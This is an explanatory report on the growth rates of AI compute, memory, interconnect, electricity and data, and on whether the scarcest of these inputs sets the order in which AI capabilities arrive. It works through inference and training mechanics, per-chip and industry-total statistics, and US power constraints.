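# Growth rates of AI inputs and the order in which AI capabilities arrive

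## The inputs to AI and what makes one of them a bottleneck

Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants are large neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output through a lot of simple arithmetic. Companies need six inputs to build and run these networks. Compute is how fast chips can do arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), but the word also means the total arithmetic used to make a model. Memory capacity is how many bytes a chip's fast memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second move between that memory and the chip's arithmetic units. Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips. Electricity powers all this hardware. Data is the text, images, recordings and practice problems a model learns from.

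These inputs grow at different speeds, and different uses of AI depend on them to different degrees. The scarcest input might therefore determine the order in which AI gets good at tasks such as reading very long documents, working alone for hours, making video and controlling a robot.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Inference means running a model after training has produced it. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modelled inference in enough detail to follow a single request. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with 1 trillion parameters. Only 32 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word) because Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers consist of separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia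 chips with a total of 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processors.

Kimi's weights take up half a byte each and fill 500 gigabytes of that memory. The chips have to fetch a weight before they can multiply by it, and fetching all of them takes about 0.9 milliseconds at the rack's full bandwidth.

Suppose a user sends a document of 8,000 tokens and wants an answer of 1,000. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. Each weight fetched from memory is used for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes far longer than the fetching. Prefill produces a KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the model can reuse instead of reprocessing the document. In this example, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes.

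In decode, which follows prefill, the model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the weights and the KV cache again. Operators reduce this memory traffic by batching many users' requests, so that one read of the weights serves them all. For a batch of 200 such requests, Epoch AI's figures imply that prefill takes roughly 200 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of memory traffic, while decode takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 970 of memory traffic. Work is usually called compute-bound when the speed of arithmetic limits it and memory-bound when the arithmetic units have to wait for data, as SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* explains.

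Real racks take longer than these ideal times. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their stated compute and 30% of their stated bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also reflects time spent on traffic between chips.

Batching helps with the weights but not with the KV cache, because each user needs a separate cache, as imec's *What is your GPU* notes. The cache also grows with the length of the text. *PackKV* (2025) reports that for CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes, while the weights take 14. Kimi has over a hundred times as many parameters, but at Epoch AI's rate its cache would need only about 3.5 gigabytes for the same text, because its designers compress the cache and store it in a number format with fewer bits. The context window, the longest text a model can take into account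 at once, therefore depends on the model's design as well as on memory.

Interconnect matters because no single chip can hold a model this large. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained the layout in a 2026 blackboard lecture with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. Operators put different experts on different chips, so at each expert layer a token's data travels to several chips and back, and any chip may need to send data to any other. This works well within the rack because its 72 chips form a scale-up domain, a group with links fast enough to serve one model almost as a single machine. Links that leave the rack are typically about eight times slower, and if an operator split one layer across two racks, half the traffic would have to use those slower links. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large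 Language Model Inference Hardware*, add that chips exchange small, frequent messages during decode, so the delay on each message matters more than the volume the links can carry.

All of this draws power. Each chip uses around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), or about 72 kilowatts for the rack's chips alone. Where the grid cannot supply that much power, the chips sit unused in warehouses.

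### How training differs

Data is used earlier, when the developer trains the model. Training runs text through the network much as prefill does, then runs a second pass backwards to work out how to adjust each weight. This takes about six operations per active parameter per token, compared with two for inference. Developers process such large batches that reading the weights takes little time per token, so compute limits the speed. MatX puts the efficiency of typical models at about 70% in training and 10% in inference. Small delays between chips also do less harm in training because nobody is waiting for a reply.

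The contrast is weaker in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model practises on problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. The model generates each attempt through decode, which needs a lot of memory bandwidth. Training an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools and little human direction, can therefore strain the same inputs as running one.

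### Putting growth rates on one scale

Publications state growth as a factor per year, a doubling time or a factor per two years. If an input grows by a factor *g* each year, its two-year factor is *g*², and its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the growth in computing power sold each quarter both as 2.5 times a year and as a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* uses doubling times, and *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses two-year factors.

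| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | Factor per two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 9 months | 6.3 |
| Peak compute of server hardware (Gholami and colleagues) | 1.7 | 15 months | 3.0 |
| Memory capacity of AI hardware (Epoch AI) | 1.2 | 4 years | 1.4 |

Small differences in growth rates compound into large gaps. Gholami and colleagues estimate that memory bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.6 every two years, and compute by a factor of 3.0. Over twenty years, bandwidth would grow about a hundredfold and compute 60,000-fold. These rates are for a single chip, so they leave out growth in the number of chips companies buy.

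### What makes an input a bottleneck

The bottleneck is the input for which a small increase would raise output the most, given the current amounts of the other inputs. Growth rates affect which input is the bottleneck only by changing these amounts over time.

In an imaginary service, every request uses one unit of compute and one unit of memory bandwidth. The service starts with 100 units of compute and 10 of bandwidth. Each year, its compute doubles and its bandwidth triples.

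| Year | Compute | Bandwidth | Requests served | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | Bandwidth |
| 3 | 800 | 270 | 270 | Bandwidth |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,430 | 2,430 | Bandwidth |
| 6 | 6,400 | 7,290 | 6,400 | Compute |

The faster-growing input limits the service for more than five years, because compute started out abundant. Something similar seems to be happening now. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI memory bandwidth is growing 4.1 times a year and its compute 3.4 times, yet it considers bandwidth the main bottleneck for inference today and expects compute to become the main bottleneck only in the long run. On a single chip, bandwidth has historically grown more slowly than compute. At Epoch's estimated rates, bandwidth grows only about 20% a year relative to compute, so even a twofold shortage of bandwidth would take nearly four years to close.

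The bottleneck also depends on the workload, even when the chips and model stay the same. In Epoch AI's example, where operators use idle compute during decode to start on the next prefill, extra bandwidth raises the rack's output until about 870 people share the rack. With more users, only extra compute helps.

Real systems, unlike the imaginary service, don't combine inputs in fixed proportions. Gholami and colleagues describe a training method that discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of five while using 20% more compute. Kimi's compressed cache involves a similar tradeoff. If engineers can substitute another input for a scarce one, the shortage limits the system less than a simple count of inputs would suggest.

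Inputs also differ in how much room they have to expand. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They can get little more of either by outbidding phone makers, so further growth requires more factories.

### Three dates for one ability

Arrival can mean when an ability is first demonstrated, when it becomes reliable, or when it becomes affordable at scale. One good demonstration is enough to meet the first definition. Reliability requires a stated success rate, because a model that meets a 50% threshold may still fail a 99% one. An ability is affordable at scale when ordinary customers can use it routinely at a price they will pay.

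Long context shows how far apart an ability's first demonstration and its wide use can be. By spring 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a million tokens, but Patel noted in his conversation with Pope that it cost 50% more beyond 200,000. Supply falls even faster than prices suggest. By Epoch AI's estimate, the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for Kimi users who send 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million for those who send 128,000-token requests. Epoch AI also found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Falling prices can make an ability affordable years after its first demonstration, with no new ability involved. The inputs that matter probably differ too, since a first demonstration depends mostly on training and wide use depends mostly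 on inference.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The idea that inputs set the order in which AI abilities arrive depends on two premises. Inputs grow at different rates, and abilities use them in different proportions. If both are true, the abilities whose inputs grow fastest mature first.

The claim that inputs grow at different rates is the easiest of these to support, but the differences help with forecasting only if they last. If buyers and chip designers respond to every shortage by spending more on the scarce input, the growth rates will converge or their order will reverse. There are signs of this. Compute grew faster than memory for two decades, but Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for agent workloads, a measure that includes memory and links between chips, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute alone. A forecast that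 assumed memory would continue to grow more slowly than compute would have been too pessimistic about agents.

Ma and Patterson offer the clearest evidence for the claim about proportions. They list the main trends in language models and mark the inputs that each one strains. Diffusion, a method that produces a whole image at once and then refines it, needs only more compute, which they consider relatively easy to supply. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, strain memory capacity and bandwidth, and long context and multimodal models have the same marks in their table. If that is right, input growth might explain why image generation came before long context, but it could not explain the order of long context and reasoning. Rapid redesign would also count against this step of the argument, because a compressed cache can change an ability's needs by more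 than hardware grows in several years.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion about order doesn't follow from growth rates alone, because the order also depends on how much more of each input an ability needs. If an ability needs twice as much of an input that grows 1.3 times a year, the input will be sufficient in under three years, whereas a hundredfold increase in an input that grows fourfold a year will take more than three. A fair test must therefore account for how much more of each input an ability required at the start. The clearest evidence against the conclusion would be abilities that matured in a different order even after accounting for those requirements, or in an order better explained by new algorithms, customer demand or the ease of checking answers.

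Matching dates are also not enough to identify a bottleneck. Gholami and colleagues proposed an early version of the hypothesis when they observed that researchers designed larger models each time the memory on a chip grew. Patel similarly suggested to Pope that developers may have had to wait for racks with enough memory to hold models much larger than GPT-4 of 2023. Eight of Nvidia's older Hopper chips offered 640 gigabytes, while the newer racks offer more than ten terabytes. Pope agreed that the bigger scale-up domains mattered a great deal, but credited their bandwidth, since operators could already have spread a large model's layers over several racks. In the newer racks, 72 chips can read the weights in parallel where 8 did before, so a large model can answer quickly. Both accounts fit the same hardware and release dates, but the bottleneck is memory capacity in Patel's and bandwidth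 in Pope's.

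## Statistics on compute, memory and interconnect

Growth statistics for AI hardware measure either what one chip can do or what all the chips sold can do together. Per chip, compute has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades, but the published industry totals seem to show the opposite.

The older figures come from Gholami and colleagues, who fitted trend lines to about twenty years of server hardware, starting in 1998. Most of the newer ones come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated November 2026, and from related datasets.

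| Quantity | Factor per year | Period | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute | 1.73 | 20 years from 1998 | FLOP/s, server hardware | Gholami and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.26 | 20 years from 1998 | Bytes/s, by generation of memory | Gholami and colleagues |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.18 | 20 years from 1998 | Bytes/s, by generation of link | Gholami and colleagues |
| Memory capacity | 1.41 | Around 2018–2022 | Bytes per chip | Gholami and colleagues |
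| Peak compute | 1.6 | Since 2015 | FLOP/s per chip | Epoch AI |
| Memory capacity | 1.19 | 2010–2023 | Bytes per chip | Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.18 | 2010–2023 | Bytes/s per chip | Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 | Since 2022 | Bytes/s, all AI chips shipped | Epoch AI |
| Compute | 3.3 | Since 2022 | H100-equivalents, all AI chips | Epoch AI |
| New compute | 2.5 | Since 2024 | H100-equivalents sold per quarter | Epoch AI |
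| Frontier training compute | 5 | Since 2020 | FLOP per training run | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | Since 2023 | Peak bit-operations per second per dollar | Epoch AI |

An H100-equivalent is the peak compute of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts another chip to H100-equivalents by dividing that chip's peak rate for calculations with 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

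In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee named the gap in the first two rows the memory wall. Gholami and colleagues retell their argument. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast memory on the chip and must fetch the other 20% from main memory. If the fetch takes more than five cycles, memory alone limits the speed, and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

Part of the historical gap comes from number formats. Gholami and colleagues credit AI chips' move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold gain in compute. Halving the size of each number also doubles how many the same bandwidth can deliver each second, but a rate in bytes per second doesn't reflect that gain. Epoch AI notes that the common formats have since shrunk to 8 or 4 bits and have little or no room to shrink further. Growth in compute per chip may therefore slow.

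### What one chip can do

The next table lists Nvidia's main AI chips since 2020. The last two columns show bandwidth and memory capacity, each divided by compute. One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Chip and year of first shipments | 8-bit compute (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up domain (chips) | Bytes per 1,000 operations | GB per PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
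| A100 (2020) | 0.62 | 80 | 2.0 | 8 | 3.2 | 128 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.98 | 80 | 3.35 | 8 | 1.7 | 40 |
| H200 (2024) | 1.98 | 141 | 4.8 | 8 | 2.4 | 71 |
| GB200 (2024) | 5.0 | 192 | 8.0 | 72 | 1.6 | 38 |
| GB300 (2025) | 5.0 | 288 | 8.0 | 72 | 1.6 | 58 |
| Rubin (2026) | 17.5 | 288 | 22 | 72 | 1.3 | 16 |

GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* give the older chips' specifications. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives Rubin's memory figures. Rubin's compute per chip is Nvidia's total for a data centre of 40,000 Rubin chips, divided by 40,000.

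Between the H100 and Rubin, which are about four years apart, compute per chip rose 8.8-fold, bandwidth 6.6-fold and memory capacity 3.6-fold. The annual growth factors are 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4. Compute has grown at its historical rate, while bandwidth has grown much faster than the factor of 1.26 that Gholami and colleagues measured. Starting from the H100 makes bandwidth growth look faster, though. From the A100 to Rubin, the annual factors are about 1.7 for compute and 1.5 for bandwidth, because the H100 had more than three times the A100's compute but only two-thirds more bandwidth.

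The ratios also move up and down because Nvidia's new generations mostly add compute, while the upgrades between them mostly add memory. The H200 is an H100 with 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth, and the GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but the same 8-bit compute. A growth rate measured from a new generation to an upgrade will therefore overstate how fast memory is growing, and one measured from an upgrade to a new generation will understate it.

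The measured growth in compute also depends on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin has 5 times the GB200's compute for 4-bit inference, but 3.5 times for 4-bit training. Bandwidth rose 2.75-fold from the GB200 to Rubin.

Designers can also change these proportions late. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* reported that Nvidia's early announcements listed Rubin with 13 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 50 PFLOP/s of 4-bit compute. By January 2026 the bandwidth had risen to 22 terabytes per second, while the compute figure was the same. A forecast based on the first specification would have underestimated Rubin's bandwidth by about 40%.

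### Has total bandwidth overtaken total compute?

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second. This bandwidth appears to have grown faster than total compute, whether compute grew by a factor of 3.3 per year, as in the table, or 3.4, which Epoch AI has also quoted.

An industry total is the number of chips multiplied by what the average chip can do. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The combined compute of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip must have been about 20% more powerful. Industry totals grow much faster than single-chip figures because the number of chips is rising. That rise cannot explain why bandwidth would overtake compute, since every extra chip adds some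 of both.

More memory on each chip could explain it, and buyers did shift toward a chip with more memory for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of combined H100 and H200 shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025. But the A100, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the compute in Epoch AI's 2022 data, had more bandwidth per unit of compute than any later chip in the table. That ratio fell as buyers moved to the H100 and then to Blackwell, the generation of the GB200 and GB300.

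Epoch AI's own data show this fall in bandwidth per unit of compute. The chips it counts for 2022 had about 3.0 bytes of bandwidth for every 1,000 operations. For all the chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, the figure is about 1.8, close to that of an H100. Since the ratio dropped by 40%, total bandwidth cannot have grown faster than total compute over that period.

The two published rates probably differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI fitted the compute trend to the amount sold in each quarter. The bandwidth rate describes a running total that starts from zero in 2022, and such totals grow quickly at first even if sales stay flat. A company that sold the same number of chips every quarter would double its running total in the second.

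Measured as running totals, compute again grew faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, against about 0.28 million for the chips sold in 2022, or growth of 4.1 times a year. Multiplying the 2022 shipments by each chip's rated bandwidth gives about 1.7 million terabytes per second, and bandwidth grew 3.5 times a year from there to reach 70 million. Compute thus gained about 20% a year on bandwidth, compared with 37% in the two decades that Gholami and colleagues studied. Most of the 20% gain came from the switch from the A100 to the H100.

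Growth rates also depend on the period chosen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of compute grew about sixfold in 2023, before growth slowed to the rate in the table. Comparing 4.1 for bandwidth with 2.5 for compute would exaggerate bandwidth's lead, because the bandwidth trend starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 boom, while the compute trend starts in 2024. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, as Epoch AI notes.

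This removes one apparent reason to expect memory-intensive uses to catch up. The better reason is that bandwidth per chip has recently grown at a rate much closer to that of compute than it used to.

### Memory capacity and links between chips

Memory capacity is harder to determine than bandwidth. Estimates of its growth per chip range from 1.19 to 1.41 times a year, depending on the chips and years sampled, and published capacities can differ even for the same chip. SemiAnalysis lists 180 gigabytes for the B200, while *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives 192 gigabytes for the GB200, which uses the same processor.

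Manufacturers can add memory to a chip by making each layer of HBM denser, putting more layers in a stack or placing more stacks around the processor, but all of these have limits. The stacks must sit right next to the processor, and they can use only two of its edges because the other two carry links to the outside. Taller stacks lead to more waste. If 99% of layers bond correctly, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but fewer than 90% of twelve-layer stacks do. Patel and colleagues nonetheless expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry 1,024 gigabytes, almost 13 times as much as the A100.

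Industry totals for capacity are mostly forecasts or sums of money. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) projects that custom chips such as Google's TPU will need 35 times as many bits of HBM in 2028 as in 2024, which is growth of 2.4 times a year. Memory per chip grows almost fivefold in this projection, which implies about seven times as many chips. Epoch AI measures the whole HBM market in dollars, using the memory maker Micron's estimates of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Spending nearly doubled, but dollar figures don't distinguish extra memory from higher prices, and prices jumped in the shortage of early 2026.

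The clearest interconnect figures are for NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips in the same scale-up domain. It carried 600 gigabytes per second for each A100 and 900 for each H100 and H200, and it carries 3,600 for each Rubin. Its speed rose fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, or 1.4 times a year, compared with the historical 1.18. These figures add up traffic in both directions, whereas network links are usually rated in one. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives each Rubin chip 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second of network bandwidth to the rest of the data centre, about a ninth of what NVLink carries in one direction.

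Larger domains have mattered more than faster links. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, 32 times as much as a group of eight H100s. A factor of nine came from Nvidia's move from 8 chips per domain to 72 with Blackwell, and Rubin stays at 72. An annual growth rate for domain size would be misleading because it would present a single redesign as a trend.

The product names make such a mistake easy. Nvidia first announced the Rubin rack as the NVL144, which TweakTown described as "far larger" than the NVL72. The 144 referred to pieces of silicon, and each chip package contains two, so the rack still had 72 packages. Nvidia went back to the name NVL72 in January 2026, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on Rubin.

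### Training runs and prices

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, faster than the world's supply of compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Developers have used more chips, trained for longer and bought better hardware, and the cost of a training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the interval understates the uncertainty in the current rate.

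Training runs can keep outgrowing the world's supply of compute only if their developers take a rising share of it. That has been happening, with OpenAI's computing power growing about fourfold a year through 2025 while the world's roughly tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, grow theirs a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years. Unless the whole industry speeds up, frontier training must at some point slow to the industry's pace. Compute at the largest single sites is already growing at close to the industry's longer-run rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year.

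Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The overall trend was growth of 1.49 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66, but performance per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The measure counts bit-operations, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as two 4-bit ones, and a shorter number format doesn't automatically raise the result. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses what the companies pay to have them made, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

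Performance here means arithmetic only. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H100 or H200 costs $25,000 and a B300, the processor in the GB300, costs $43,000. At those prices, a dollar buys about one and a half times as much 8-bit compute on a B300 as on an H200, but roughly the same memory bandwidth. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI uses one price for the H100 and the more expensive H200. Still, it suggests that cheaper compute helps less with work limited by memory bandwidth.

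### Mixing single-chip rates with industry totals

A teaching calculator from Stanford shows how easily these rates get mixed up. Its default annual growth rates are 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for interconnect and 15% for energy capacity. It uses the lowest rate as the growth of usable compute, which makes energy the bottleneck. It then subtracts growth in demand, set at 310%, and reports a gap of minus 295%.

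The growth rates for chip production and energy are for industry totals, but those for bandwidth and interconnect measure improvement from one hardware generation to the next and leave out growth in the number of chips. When students follow the page's suggestion to raise energy growth to 50%, the bottleneck moves to memory bandwidth because its 28% growth rate is then the lowest shown.

Converting the growth rates to a common basis changes how they compare. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the 2.5-fold annual growth in the performance of leading systems to 1.6 times more chips and 1.6 times more performance per chip. The same growth in chip numbers can serve as a rough guide for the industry. Energy growth also needs converting, since chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, according to Epoch AI.

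| Input | Calculator's rate, with energy at 50% | Rate for the industry total | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 45% | 150% | Epoch AI's figure for new compute |
| Memory bandwidth | 28% | 105% | 1.28 × 1.6 chips |
| Interconnect | 35% | 116% | 1.35 × 1.6 chips |
| Energy | 50% | 110% | 1.5 × 1.4 work per watt |

After the conversion, memory bandwidth still has the lowest growth rate, but it is almost level with energy and interconnect, and a slightly different estimate of chip numbers would change the order. Identifying a bottleneck also requires knowing the current amount of each input. The Stanford page calls its calculator a "pedagogical toy" and warns that the inputs depend on one another and that training and inference have different limits.

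### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the AI computing revenue the company reports every quarter. That revenue totaled $102 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Epoch AI divides it among chip models using remarks from Nvidia's earnings reports, then divides each model's share by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. If the estimated price is 10% too high, the chip count is about 10% too low.

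Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported sales of 4 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million for Hopper, 8% more than he reported, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, 15% below his figure.

The other companies' chips are harder to count. Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue and a model of TPU production costs to estimate Google's purchases, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei. It is least sure about Amazon, for which it has one company disclosure, some known data centres and a few analysts' estimates. Most intervals for one type of chip in one quarter run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

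Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together. The two chips have the same compute rating but different bandwidths, so the mix affects estimates of total bandwidth but not of total compute. Epoch AI assumed that the H200 replaced the H100 along an S-shaped curve and sampled thousands of possible curves, giving more weight to those that matched six public clues, such as reports of when mass production began. It also tested how its choice among versions of other chips affected the result, and found growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year.

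The 90% interval for growth in compute is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. Comparisons between compute and bandwidth are more certain than these ranges suggest, because both totals use the same chip counts, so an error in the counts moves both in the same direction.

All these figures count chips sold, which may sit unused for months until a building, power and cooling are ready. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running by then if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

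## Statistics on electricity and training data

The electricity supply limits how much of the growth in chip sales turns into working compute. More efficient chips loosen that limit by doing more arithmetic per watt. Training data is harder to total because one kind can't always replace another. Even a trillion words of web text won't teach a robot to fold a shirt, so each kind of data needs its own count.

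### Growth in AI's electricity use

Estimates of this growth range from 17% to 130% a year because they measure different things. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) measures electricity consumption, which rose 17% in 2025 across all data centres and 50% in those focused on AI.

Capacity, the most power a site can draw, is growing faster. According to satellite tracking by the IEA, data centres designed for AI more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, slightly more than doubling each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth factor of 2.3 per year. Consumption trails capacity because operators fill new buildings gradually, and Epoch AI finds that average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity.

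Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The estimate assumes all the chips run at full load at once, so actual consumption is lower.

The next table gives Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites, along with each site's compute per megawatt (MW). Power here means IT power, which excludes cooling.

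| Site and owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle gets about a third less compute from each megawatt than the others, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there. The order of the top two sites is uncertain. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. About one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

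### How much compute the power allows

Epoch AI estimates that chips do roughly 40% more work per watt each year. Its growth rates for single-site records are consistent with that estimate. The record for compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the record for power grows 2.3-fold, which implies 43% more compute per watt each year.

Growth in compute is growth in power multiplied by growth in compute per watt. The table applies the 40% figure to each measure of power. Its first row uses a US Energy Information Administration forecast reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026).

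| Measure of power | Power, factor per year | Compute it allows, factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| US electricity generation, 2026 forecast | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 1.17 | 1.6 |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, forecast for 2025–2030 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Power of frontier training runs | 2.0 | 2.8 |
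| Capacity of data centres designed for AI | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Capacity of the largest single site | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Sales of new compute are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, which requires power to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Power capacity has been growing faster than that, but the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use only three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. That would limit compute growth to a factor of 1.7 a year unless efficiency improves faster than it has.

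The present pace of growth can't last long. If the 30 GW of 2025 kept growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, it would reach about 550 GW by the end of 2030, whereas the IEA projects that all the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 GW.

The energy an AI task takes depends on software as well as on the energy chips use per operation. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year as both have improved. New uses offset much of this saving, because video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply, and a thousandfold increase cancels three years of tenfold gains.

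### Does power limit AI in the United States?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, forecast that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and noted that US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, argue that the grid cannot keep up. They expect yearly additions of data centre capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. They estimate that the grid gains barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to over 20 GW a year by the end of the decade, and data centres have to share this new capacity with every other new user.

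Firm capacity is what grid operators can count on when supply is tightest. Solar farms add little firm capacity because the tightest hours now come around sunset. The large amounts of solar under construction therefore help less than their rated output suggests. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the country's spare firm capacity, after reserves, will turn negative by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, fell about 6,500 MW short of its reserve target in its auction for 2027/28. The shortfall in the next auction was 6,831 MW, according to a December 2026 article in EconoTimes.

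Waits for equipment and grid connections add to the delay. Gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for transformers at four or five years and reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the US has enough energy but can't connect new sites and plants to the grid fast enough. The median power plant waited 55 months for a connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005.

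Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks the US will probably be able to meet AI's demand for power. Power costs little compared with chips, so operators can afford expensive ways of getting it. SpaceXAI (then xAI), for example, installed gas turbines and opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. Ostrovsky also points to spare capacity in the existing grid, which utilities size for a few peak hours. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% during those hours, equivalent to switching off for 22 hours, the grid could carry another 76 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

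Much of the disagreement is about demand. Ostrovsky projects that US AI data centres will reach 100 GW by 2030 if trends continue. Forecasts by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues imply additions of about 240 GW over five years, assuming steady growth in between, but they count all data centres. New firm capacity and flexible demand could cover much of the 100 GW but would fall far short of 240 GW.

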